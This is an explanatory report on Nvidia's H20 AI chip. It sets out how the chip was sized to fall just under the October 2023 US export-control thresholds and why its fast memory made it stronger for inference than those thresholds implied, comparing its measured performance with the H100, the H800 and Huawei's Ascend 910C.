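# Nvidia's H20 chip and US export controls in 2025: what technical analysis could and could not decide

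## What was the H20, and what did the export rules measure?

The H20 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, built for customers in China. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the more powerful H100, which US export rules kept out of China at the time. Nvidia reduced the H20's computing power to just under the limits that the US government had set in October 2023, and gave it very fast memory, which those limits did not cover. Chinese companies could therefore buy it without a US license until April 2025, when the government began to require one. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August it made them conditional on a payment of 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

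Both sides of the dispute argued from the chip's specifications, so it helps to know which specifications had legal weight and which had none.

### How the United States controls exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers export controls. BIS (2026) says it aims to advance "U.S. national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". These objectives can conflict when the product is a chip worth billions of dollars a year to an American company.

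The basic instrument of export control is the license requirement, a rule that a company may export a product to a given place or user only with BIS's permission. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements*, a brochure for new exporters, lists the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use as facts that can trigger one. A license requirement is not formally a ban, since the exporter can apply and BIS can approve the application. The chance of approval depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to the requirement. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule, set a presumption of denial for applications to send the listed AI chips to China, which in practice comes close to a ban.

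Most chip controls use a list of technical descriptions published by BIS, and any product that fits one needs a license for the destinations named. An end-use control instead applies because of what someone will do with the product, whatever its specifications. BIS has long had such controls for military intelligence and supercomputers, and in November 2026 it added one for data centers that rent out computing power remotely. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, even if the data center is in a third country.

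BIS can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a license. *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes BIS's advice to recipients, who may have to resolve warning signs about a foreign customer, apply for a license before shipping, or both. Such a letter takes effect quickly and binds only the recipient, so competitors and the public may learn of it only when the recipient discloses it. The government used this kind of direct notice for the H20 in April 2025.

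### Training and inference

AI developers use chips like the H20 for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that calculation speed usually limits training, while memory speed more often limits inference. The rate at which a chip can read its memory is its memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). AI chips get high rates from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in the same package.

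### The first rule and the H800

The United States has restricted Nvidia's sales of its leading AI processors to China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). BIS released the first version of the control on October 7, 2022. It applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Fast links matter because a large training run has to spread over many chips that constantly exchange results.

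The rule restricted only chips that met both parts of this test. Nvidia therefore made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links but were otherwise much the same. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on a system for running large models at the Chinese company ByteDance, lists the H800 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and the A800 at 312 trillion operations. These figures match those of the H100 and the A100.

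BIS closed this route a year later, explaining in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the original control "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS named no products in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. It kept the old threshold for computing power (National Law Review, 2023) but removed the criterion for links, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it from the control.

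### The October 2023 thresholds

The 2023 rule rests on two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. For most purposes, TPP is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

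BIS also settled some points that manufacturers might otherwise have exploited. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation uses "dense" speeds, which assume that the chip performs every multiplication, not the higher "sparse" speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the computing power of a restricted one. Dividing a large chip into four equal pieces would cut both the TPP and the area of each piece to a quarter, so the performance density would not change.

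The rule then sorts data-center chips into two classes, under an entry in the control list called 3A090. The upper class, 3A090.a, contains chips with either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower class, 3A090.b, is for chips that BIS considered less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". It contains chips with either

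- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exception let companies ship data-center chips in the lower class to China without a license, but they had to notify BIS first and give the government 25 days to object. Chips below both classes required neither a license nor a notification under 3A090.

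### Where the H20 fell

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. At 16 bits it performs 148 trillion, which gives the same TPP (148 × 16 = 2,368). The threshold was 2,400, so the H20 was 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below it.

Calculating the density requires the area of the silicon. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, lists 814 square millimeters for both the H100 and its successor, the H200. If the H20, as a downgraded Hopper chip, uses silicon of the same size, its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold at which a chip with this TPP would have entered the lower class. The result does not depend much on the exact area, because the density would reach 3.2 only if the area were 740 square millimeters or less.

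The H20's density of 2.9 is well above 1.6, however, so it already met the density half of the other test for the lower class. Only the TPP threshold of 2,400 kept it out. Nvidia could have raised the TPP of a chip this size to about 2,600 before density became a problem, which suggests that it set the H20's speed to stay under the 2,400 threshold. The chip's size also helped, because the density formula divides by area, so a large chip running far below its potential has a low density.

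These calculations do not include memory. TPP depends on operations and bit length, and density adds only area. Nvidia could therefore give the chip any amount of memory, at any speed, without bringing it closer to the 2023 thresholds. A less restrictive entry in the same part of the list, 3A991.p, does include the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, but it expressly excludes "volatile memories", which include HBM.

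The specifications of the two chips, with dense computing speeds throughout, are these:

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing power (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| 16-bit computing power (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 15% |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
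| Chip-to-chip links | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| TPP (calculated) | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15% |
| Performance density (calculated, 814 mm² of silicon) | 2.9 | 19.4 | 15% |

The 8-bit speeds and the memory figures come from Liu (2026), *Think Before You Grid-Search*, a paper on tuning the systems that run language models. The H20's 16-bit speed and link speed come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The remaining H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page, which lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a sparse figure twice the dense one. Comparing that figure with the H20's 296 trillion would suggest that the H100 is 13 times as fast at calculation, but it is 6.7 times as fast on the dense measure used in the rule.

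The H20 has about 85 percent less computing power than the H100, but Nvidia did not reduce its memory or link speed. Nvidia had slowed the links for the H800 because the 2022 rule included link speed as a criterion. After BIS dropped that criterion, slowing the links would not have helped Nvidia comply, and the H20 has the same 900 GB/s as the H100. Nvidia later produced a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory, the same as the H200. The larger memory did not change the chip's TPP or density.

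### Designing to the line

The 2023 rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 25 and took effect on November 17. On November 9, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the replacement, the H20, and two smaller companions, the L20 and L2, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, published by the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They reported that Nvidia already had samples and wrote that it was "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". They expected mass production within a month, which was too early; TweakTown later gave the second quarter of 2024.

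"Circumvent" is their word, and it is debatable. Nvidia broke no rule by selling a chip below a published threshold, and a threshold exists partly so that companies can tell what they may sell. Commenters on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS rejected the complaint as overstated but simplified the calculation anyway. A clear threshold also lets engineers design a chip to stay below it while improving whatever it doesn't measure.

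Whether the H20 defeated the rule's purpose depends on how one reads that purpose. In the heading to its explanation of the new thresholds, BIS gave the aim as ensuring control over chips "for AI training". The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing power, which makes it much weaker for training, so on that reading the rule worked. But BIS also expressed concern in the same document about China's "development and deployment" of advanced models, and deployment means inference, where fast memory matters a lot. The thresholds BIS chose were suited mainly to limiting training, and I find no sign in them that it considered memory.

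Nvidia's American rival AMD also designed a chip, the MI308, to meet the government's limits, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut* (2025) reported. When the government imposed its new license requirement in April 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed that the MI308 needed a license too.

### Timeline

- **November 9, 2023:** SemiAnalysis reports on the H20.
- **November 17, 2023:** The October 2023 rule takes effect.
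- **April 9, 2025:** The US government informs Nvidia that the H20 needs a license for China.
- **July 2025:** The government says that it will grant licenses.
- **August 2025:** The government ties the licenses to a 15 percent share of revenue.
- **December 2025:** The government decides to allow sales of the H200 to China.
- **January 2026:** BIS issues a rule on licenses for chips of the H200's class.
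- **November 19, 2026:** BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.

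## How good is the H20 at running AI models?

The H20 combines fast memory with little computing power, so its value for inference depends on which of the two a job needs more. The policy debate often reduced this to the claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100. That figure goes back to the SemiAnalysis article of November 9, 2023, in which Patel and colleagues called the chip "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM [large language model] inference." This was an estimate, because no company was yet using the chip to serve customers. The sentence did not specify a model, prompt length or number of users.

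People arguing for a ban later used the figure. In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala wrote that the chip had 20 percent more "peak tokens per second" and 25 percent less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". Whether the claim is true depends mostly on the batch size.

### Prefill, decode and batches

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, a stage called prefill. In the next stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

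Both stages use the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In prefill, the chip reads each weight from memory once and applies it to every token of the prompt, perhaps thousands of them. In decode for a single user, it reads all the weights again for each token it produces. Prefill therefore keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while in decode they are mostly idle while the chip reads weights from memory.

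Operators reduce this waste by serving many users in the same step, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. The number of requests in a step is the batch size. Larger batches make each token cheaper but usually slow the answer for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measures this trade-off for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on Nvidia's H200. At 30 tokens a second per user, each chip handled 1,388 tokens a second in total, at about $0.24 per million tokens. At 100 tokens a second per user, each chip handled 249 in total, at $1.36 per million. Commercial services have a strong reason to run large batches, so a claim about inference has to hold for large batches too.

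### The roofline model

Engineers estimate which resource limits a chip with the roofline model. It starts from arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* sets it out, the highest speed a chip can reach is

speed = the smaller of (peak computing power) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

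On a graph, this limit rises with intensity and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is where intensity equals peak computing power divided by bandwidth. With 8-bit arithmetic, that is 296 / 4.0 = 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 1,979 / 3.35 = 591 for the H100.

Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 19 percent faster. Above 591, computing power limits both, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. In between, computing power limits the H20, while memory bandwidth still limits the H100. The H100 takes the lead at 88 operations per byte, where its memory can supply enough data for 296 trillion operations a second, the H20's maximum.

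### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), each occupying 8 bits, or one byte. Producing a token for one user means reading 70 GB and performing about 140 billion operations, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At batch size 1 the reading takes

- H20: 70 GB / 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds (ms)
- H100: 70 GB / 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 ms

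The arithmetic takes under half a millisecond on either chip, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The H20 produces 57 tokens a second, 19 percent more than the H100's 48. That difference matches the SemiAnalysis figure almost exactly and follows from the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths.

Each extra user in a batch adds 0.47 ms of arithmetic on the H20 and 0.07 ms on the H100, but does not add to the reading. A step takes as long as the reading or the arithmetic, whichever is longer.

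| Batch size | H20, time per step | H100, time per step | H20, total tokens/s | H100, total tokens/s | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 | H20 by 19% |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 1,771 | H20 by 19% |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 2,106 | about equal |
| 64 | 30.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 3,063 | H100, 1.4 times |
| 128 | 60.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 6,126 | H100, 2.9 times |
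| 256 | 121.1 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 12,251 | H100, 5.8 times |
| 512 | 242.2 ms | 36.2 ms | 2,114 | 14,136 | H100, 6.7 times |

The H20 reaches its computing limit at a batch size of about 37. Beyond that, total output stays at 2,114 tokens a second, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. The H100 matches that output at a batch size of about 44, and its output keeps rising until it reaches its computing limit at about 295.

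Somala's claim is badly wrong if "peak tokens per second" means the most a chip can produce in total, since the H100's peak in these figures is almost seven times the H20's. It can be right only about the speed that a single user sees. Bandwidth also can't fully explain the 25 percent cut in delay, because going from 20.9 to 17.5 ms saves 16 percent.

The H20 does worse at prefill. Processing a 4,000-token prompt takes as much arithmetic as 4,000 decode steps for one user, but the chip reads the weights only once. At peak speed, this takes 1.9 seconds on the H20 and 0.3 seconds on the H100. The H20 then generates each token of the answer 3.4 ms faster, so it catches up after about 470 tokens. Even with a single user, the H20 finishes first only if the answer is more than about 12 percent as long as the prompt. The H100 would be faster at summarizing a long document in a paragraph.

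### What the example leaves out

During decode, the chip keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value (KV) cache and reads this cache at each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the 16-bit cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. Batching does not reduce the cache storage or reads needed per user, because each user has a separate cache.

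For a model of this kind, accounting for the cache narrows the H100's lead considerably. Reading 256 caches of 1.3 GB adds about 83 ms to a step on the H20 and 99 ms on the H100. If this reading doesn't overlap with the chip's other work, a step takes about 204 ms on the H20 and 120 ms on the H100. The H100's lead at a batch of 256 falls from 5.8 times to 1.7 times. The batch size at which the H100 matches the H20 rises only slightly, from 44 to about 51. The sixfold gap in the simple example is therefore close to a worst case for the H20 and applies when contexts are very short.

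**Memory capacity.** A batch of 256 with these contexts needs about 400 GB, so the model has to run on several chips. On a single chip, the weights leave 26 GB free on the H20, enough for about 20 users with 4,000-token contexts, and 10 GB on the H100, enough for about 7. Neither chip could reach a batch of 44. Because the H20 can serve more users at once, it would produce nearly three times as many tokens in total as the H100, so the 20 percent claim understates its advantage in this single-chip arrangement.

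**Mixture-of-experts models.** Many recent large models, including DeepSeek's, consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. With a large batch, the chip still reads nearly all the experts, but each token needs arithmetic from only a small share. This raises the batch size at which computing power becomes the limit. Liu calculated the effect for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, on 16 H20s. Counting only the weights, the limit rises from a batch of 37 to about 670. Including the arithmetic for contexts of about 8,000 tokens lowers it to about 225. In one common way of dividing the model among the chips, memory would fill up at about 70 requests, before computing power became the limit. Another layout had room for 644. Liu had not yet tested these calculated limits against measured speeds.

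**Attention design.** Attention is the part of the model that uses the stored context, and designs differ greatly in how much arithmetic they do per byte. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, compares several. The attention in Alibaba's Qwen3 235B model performs 32 operations per byte of cache at 8 bits, well under the H20's ridge point of 74. DeepSeek-V3's attention compresses the cache but needs more arithmetic, so it performs 512 operations per byte. That is far over the H20's ridge point but under the 591 of the H800, the earlier export version of the H100.

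StepFun then estimated the cost of decode, assuming ideal efficiency and rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, a million tokens from Qwen3 would cost about $0.14 on the H800 and $0.08 on the H20. DeepSeek-V3 would be cheaper on the H800, at about $0.07 compared with $0.16 on the H20. Much of the H20's advantage on Qwen3 comes from its lower rental price. On StepFun's figures, it would produce about a quarter fewer tokens an hour than an H800.

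Developers can also adapt a model to the chip. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, modified DeepSeek-V3.1 so that the chips in a server could divide the cache instead of each reading a full copy, as is usual. On eight chips of a later H20 version with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, the change raised output by 22 to 35 percent at equal batch sizes. The modified model's average score on eight tests was almost unchanged (77.79 percent against 77.84), but it became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

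**Links and software.** Chips that share a model have to exchange results at every layer. Liu estimates that for one user on 16 H20s, each token takes at least 4.9 ms, including 4.0 ms of delay in starting these exchanges and 0.6 ms to read weights, so faster memory would barely help. Software affects all these quantities, and only measurements show how much.

### Ant Group's H20s and LMSYS's H100s

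The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs H20s on a very large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers served DeepSeek-R1 on them. With 4,096-token prompts, a server with eight H20s processed 16,500 prompt tokens a second in prefill, and another produced 5,700 tokens a second in decode.

The H20 results are usually compared with LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes running DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same design, on 96 H100s. LMSYS is a research organization that publishes work on SGLang, the open-source serving software used in both projects. It reported headline figures of 52,300 prompt tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second for an eight-chip server. Taken at face value, these figures make the H100 3.2 times as fast as the H20 in prefill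 and 3.9 times as fast in decode.

But the prompts were half as long, and the decode test used a much larger batch and made each user wait longer for each token. The same article contains results with settings nearer to Ant's:

| | H20 (Ant Group) | H100, headline result | H100, closer settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in prefill | 4,096 | 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Prompt tokens/s per server | 16,500 | 52,300 | 50,300 |
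| Context length in decode | 4,096 and up | 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| Batch size per chip in decode | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Output tokens/s per server | 5,700 | 22,300 | 17,400 |
| Time between tokens for a user (calculated) | 67 ms | 92 ms | 59 ms |
| Chips sharing the model in decode | 16 | 72 | 72 |
| Multi-token prediction | yes | no | simulated |

With the closer settings, the H100 is about three times as fast in both stages, and its users wait slightly less for each token. This is probably the best public estimate of the gap for a large commercial service, though a rough one. LMSYS only simulated multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses together. It did so by slowing the attention step artificially and assuming that 70 percent of guesses were correct. The H100 system also spread the model over more chips, which left each chip more memory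 for users. Ant published four months later and had tuned its software for the H20. Nobody ran the two chips side by side with the same software, so the estimate could plausibly be off by 20 or 30 percent in either direction, but an error of that size would not put the H20 ahead.

The H20 did better at prefill than its specifications suggest, since the H100 could in theory have been 6.7 times as fast. Assuming roughly 74 billion operations per token (twice the 37 billion active parameters, leaving out attention), Ant's H20s ran at about 52 percent of their peak computing power and the H100s at about 24 percent, since a chip with less computing power is easier to use fully.

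Ant's own service levels show the H20 reaching its computing limit in decode. Zhang and colleagues listed three, with different promises about speed:

- 12 requests per chip, under 30 ms a token: 423 tokens a second per chip
- 32 requests per chip, under 50 ms a token: 675 tokens a second
- 48 requests per chip, under 70 ms a token: 714 tokens a second

Going from 32 to 48 requests adds 50 percent more users but only 6 percent more output. The engineers saw the same limit when they tried guessing further ahead. With one request per chip, more guesses raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second, because the chip had computing power to spare. At 32 requests, more guesses cut output from 675 to 554, because checking the wrong ones took computing power away from useful work.

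### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026

A newer result makes the H20 look much stronger. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported tests of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on the 141 GB version of the H20. Eight of these chips produced up to 271 tokens a second for a single user. The best reported figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7, which is 1.42 times as high. In the number formats each chip used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak computing power but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, so the result fits the roofline model well.

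Most of the H20's speed came from a software technique called speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. In a slightly different arrangement, with the model split between two servers, the H20s generated 38 or 39 tokens a second without speculative decoding and between 148 and 174 with it. Checking guesses uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle, and even the H20 has some to spare when it serves only one user.

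The comparison with the B300 is rough, because LMSYS took the B300 figure from another published test, and 271 is the H20's best result over nine prompt lengths that gave between 183 and 271. The fastest arrangement is also impractical for a busy service, because the single server had room for only one request with a context of a million tokens. For heavier traffic, the engineers used 16 chips and produced about 4,670 output tokens a second per server, but they gave no B300 figure for the same conditions. Prefill remained slow, and reading a prompt of a million tokens took 43.7 seconds on four servers. The tests did not include the H100, so they do not directly show how the H20 compares with it. Comparing the 4,670 tokens with Ant's earlier 5,700 would not show whether the software improved, because the models differ in size and design.

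### Small batches often miss the memory limit

The 20 percent figure assumes that both chips read memory at their full rated speed, which they often do not. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed decode for one user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, an H100 reached 27 percent of the speed its bandwidth should allow. The L4, a cheap Nvidia chip with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached 81 percent.

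Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer needs to launch each of the many small operations in a step. Preparing the whole sequence in advance made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. That supports the explanation, but the H100 still reached only about 34 percent of its limit, so something else must be slowing it too. The test used ordinary PyTorch code rather than the specialized software that commercial services use, and it did not include an H20. Its results can still be used to check the 20 percent claim. If reading memory takes 27 percent of the time for each token and the rest stays the same, 19 percent more bandwidth makes token generation about 5 percent faster.

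Other measurements show that the shortfall depends on the operation. *AMMA* (2026) reports that an H100 running the attention step of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at batch size 1 used over 90 percent of its memory bandwidth and under 5 percent of its computing power, so the simple theory holds for that step. But in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), an Nvidia L40S outperformed an H100 at batch size 32, although the H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth. That test used a small model and unusually precise 32-bit arithmetic, and its operations were too small to keep the larger chip busy.

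Hopper chips waste computation when they process only a few requests at once, and this should hurt the H20 more than the H100. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) examines how these chips multiply matrices. The hardware works in blocks of 64 rows, and in decode each request normally fills one row. With one to eight requests, between 1.6 and 12.5 percent of each block holds real data, and the chip does as much computation for each empty row as for a full one.

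This hardly matters on the H100, which has ample spare computing power, but it can matter on the H20. In the worked example, 64 rows of arithmetic would take the H20 about 30 ms, longer than the 17.5 ms it needs to read the weights and longer than the H100's 20.9 ms. Careless software could therefore erase the H20's advantage even for a single user. Ant's engineers turned the multiplication around so that the requests lie along the other side of the block, which can be shorter. According to Zhang and colleagues, this raised output by 8.1 percent with two requests per chip and by about 2 percent with large batches.

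### Which work suits the H20

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, provides the most direct test of different workloads. The researchers ran the same 8-billion-parameter model on six H20s and on two H800s, treating the two sets of chips as equal in cost. The model was generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which it tries tasks and learns from the results.

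One task was a game with many short turns, so the model spent most of its time reading a growing history. The two H800s finished it in as little as 53% of the time the six H20s took. The other task was mathematics, with few turns and long written reasoning, and the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. For the same money, then, the H20 was a better choice for writing long answers but a worse one for reading long inputs.

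The H20 group had three times as many chips as the H800 group and 3.6 times the total memory bandwidth, but was at most about twice as fast at mathematics, the task that suited it. If speed scales with the number of chips, each H20 did 42 to 68 percent of the work of an H800. This assumption favors the H800, because adding chips to a small job usually brings diminishing returns, but the result does not support a 20 percent lead per chip for the H20. In the game, each H800 did up to 5.7 times the work of an H20, close to the 6.7 times expected from computing power alone.

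Comparisons with the H800 also need caution because sources give different specifications for it. *AReaL-Hex* (2025), another study of reinforcement learning on mixed chips, lists its H800s with 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while RollArt lists 3.35 TB/s. The H20 has twice the bandwidth of the H800s in *AReaL-Hex*.

The H20 is therefore well suited to decode when each chip serves few users and the answers and stored contexts are long, especially with models whose attention does little arithmetic per byte. Its large memory also helps when memory capacity limits the number of users. It is poorly suited to prefill and to cheap, high-volume services with large batches. An operator with both chips can use H800s for prefill and H20s for decode, which makes the H20 more valuable than it would be alone.

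The 20 percent claim was right about the decode speed one user sees when memory is the only limit, but wrong about inference in general. In the closest comparison available for a large service, the H20 produced about a third of the H100's output in both stages. That is roughly twice what its TPP, 15 percent of the H100's, would suggest. The export threshold therefore understated the chip's usefulness for inference, but by much less than the 20 percent claim implied.

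## Why did Chinese developers want it, and could they get the same elsewhere?

Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so its advantage over the H20 in running large services mattered little to them. Their alternatives were Huawei's chips, Nvidia chips already in the country, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. They also needed far more inference in early 2025 than a year earlier.

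### Four reasons to want more inference

In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference made up 40 percent of the use of its chips, up from about 10 percent in 2016. Barclays expected inference to make up 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2026. Both estimates appear in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Four developments lay behind the shift toward inference, and the H20 suited some of them better than others.

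Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and longer chains tend to produce better answers. A developer can therefore get better results from a finished model by using more compute for inference. That extra computation is mostly decode with long stored contexts, the workload that best suits the H20.

DeepSeek's models are a partial exception, because their attention needs more arithmetic for each byte of cache than the H20 can do in the time it takes to read that byte. Somala acknowledged that computing power matters more for these models at short and medium contexts, but argued that memory still limits them at long ones. This is doubtful for the H20, because a longer context increases cache and arithmetic in the same proportion.

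Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's practice attempts (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis, 2025). A chip that is poor at conventional training can therefore still do much of this computing, though in the RollArt experiments the H20 suited only the task with long answers and little reading. Agents, models that use tools such as web search, tend to read a lot because they have to process whatever the tools return.

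Somala describes a synthetic data loop in which a reasoning model writes training examples, developers use them to improve the base model, and the improved base model becomes a better reasoning model. No user is waiting for these answers, so the developer can run batches as large as memory allows. The H20's higher speed for a single user then gives no advantage, though its large memory still helps.

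DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store. The service had outages, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considered a shortage of computing capacity far more likely. Patel and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek deliberately served R1 slowly to save computing power. ByteDance, Tencent and others ordered more H20s after DeepSeek's releases. The H20 compares worst with the H100 when serving many users cheaply in large batches, but these buyers needed capacity and could legally order H20s in very large numbers.

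### How many chips?

Most accounts say Nvidia made about one million H20s in 2024, but the figure has less support than the number of accounts suggests. Somala took it from SemiAnalysis, IFP cited both, and CSIS wrote only that Nvidia "reportedly" shipped that many to China.

Nvidia's accounts make the figure of a million H20s plausible but don't confirm it, since Nvidia also sells other products in China. The company reported $17 billion of revenue from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At IFP's average price of $12,000, a million H20s would have brought in $12 billion, and the whole $17 billion would have paid for 1.4 million.

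*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million AI chips to China in 2024. The number of H20s would be somewhat lower. But the total includes H800s, whose export to China the United States had blocked in October 2023, so it is probably imprecise too.

On April 2, 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP divided this by a price of $12,000 per chip to get about 1.3 million chips. At $10,000 per chip the total would be 1.6 million, and at $15,000 just under 1.1 million. These figures also count orders, not deliveries, and the government told Nvidia of the license requirement a week after the report.

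IFP called the order "over six times the size of Colossus", then the largest AI computing cluster, with 200,000 Nvidia chips. That is true of the number of chips, but Colossus used H100s, as IFP said in a footnote. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so 1.33 million H20s have roughly the computing power of Colossus. Their combined memory bandwidth, however, equals that of about 1.6 million H100s.

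### Quality: the Ascend 910C

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, discussed alternatives to the H20 in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025. He thought the quantity of chips Huawei could make was "way more important" than their quality.

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which combines two of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) used in the older 910B. Blablová and Rahman list it at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, five times the H20's 148 trillion. It has more memory than the H20, 128 GB compared with 96 GB, but reads it more slowly, at 3.2 TB/s compared with the H20's 4.0 TB/s. Under the US formula its TPP would be 12,032, two and a half times the threshold for the upper class of controlled chips. On paper, Huawei was already selling a much stronger training chip than Nvidia was allowed to sell in China.

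The 910C's performance in practice is harder to establish. CSIS wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly tested the chip and found that it delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference and was unattractive for training. IFP took the H20 to be 20 percent faster than the H100, so it used this figure to rank the 910C below the H20. That ranking may be right when memory bandwidth limits performance. But in a large service, the H20 produces only about a third as much as the H100, so a chip that managed 60 percent would be well ahead of the H20. CSIS gives no model, batch size or prompt length for DeepSeek's test, so the figure doesn't show which chip is better.

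*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, later cited the same number as evidence about training, although CSIS had reported it only for inference.

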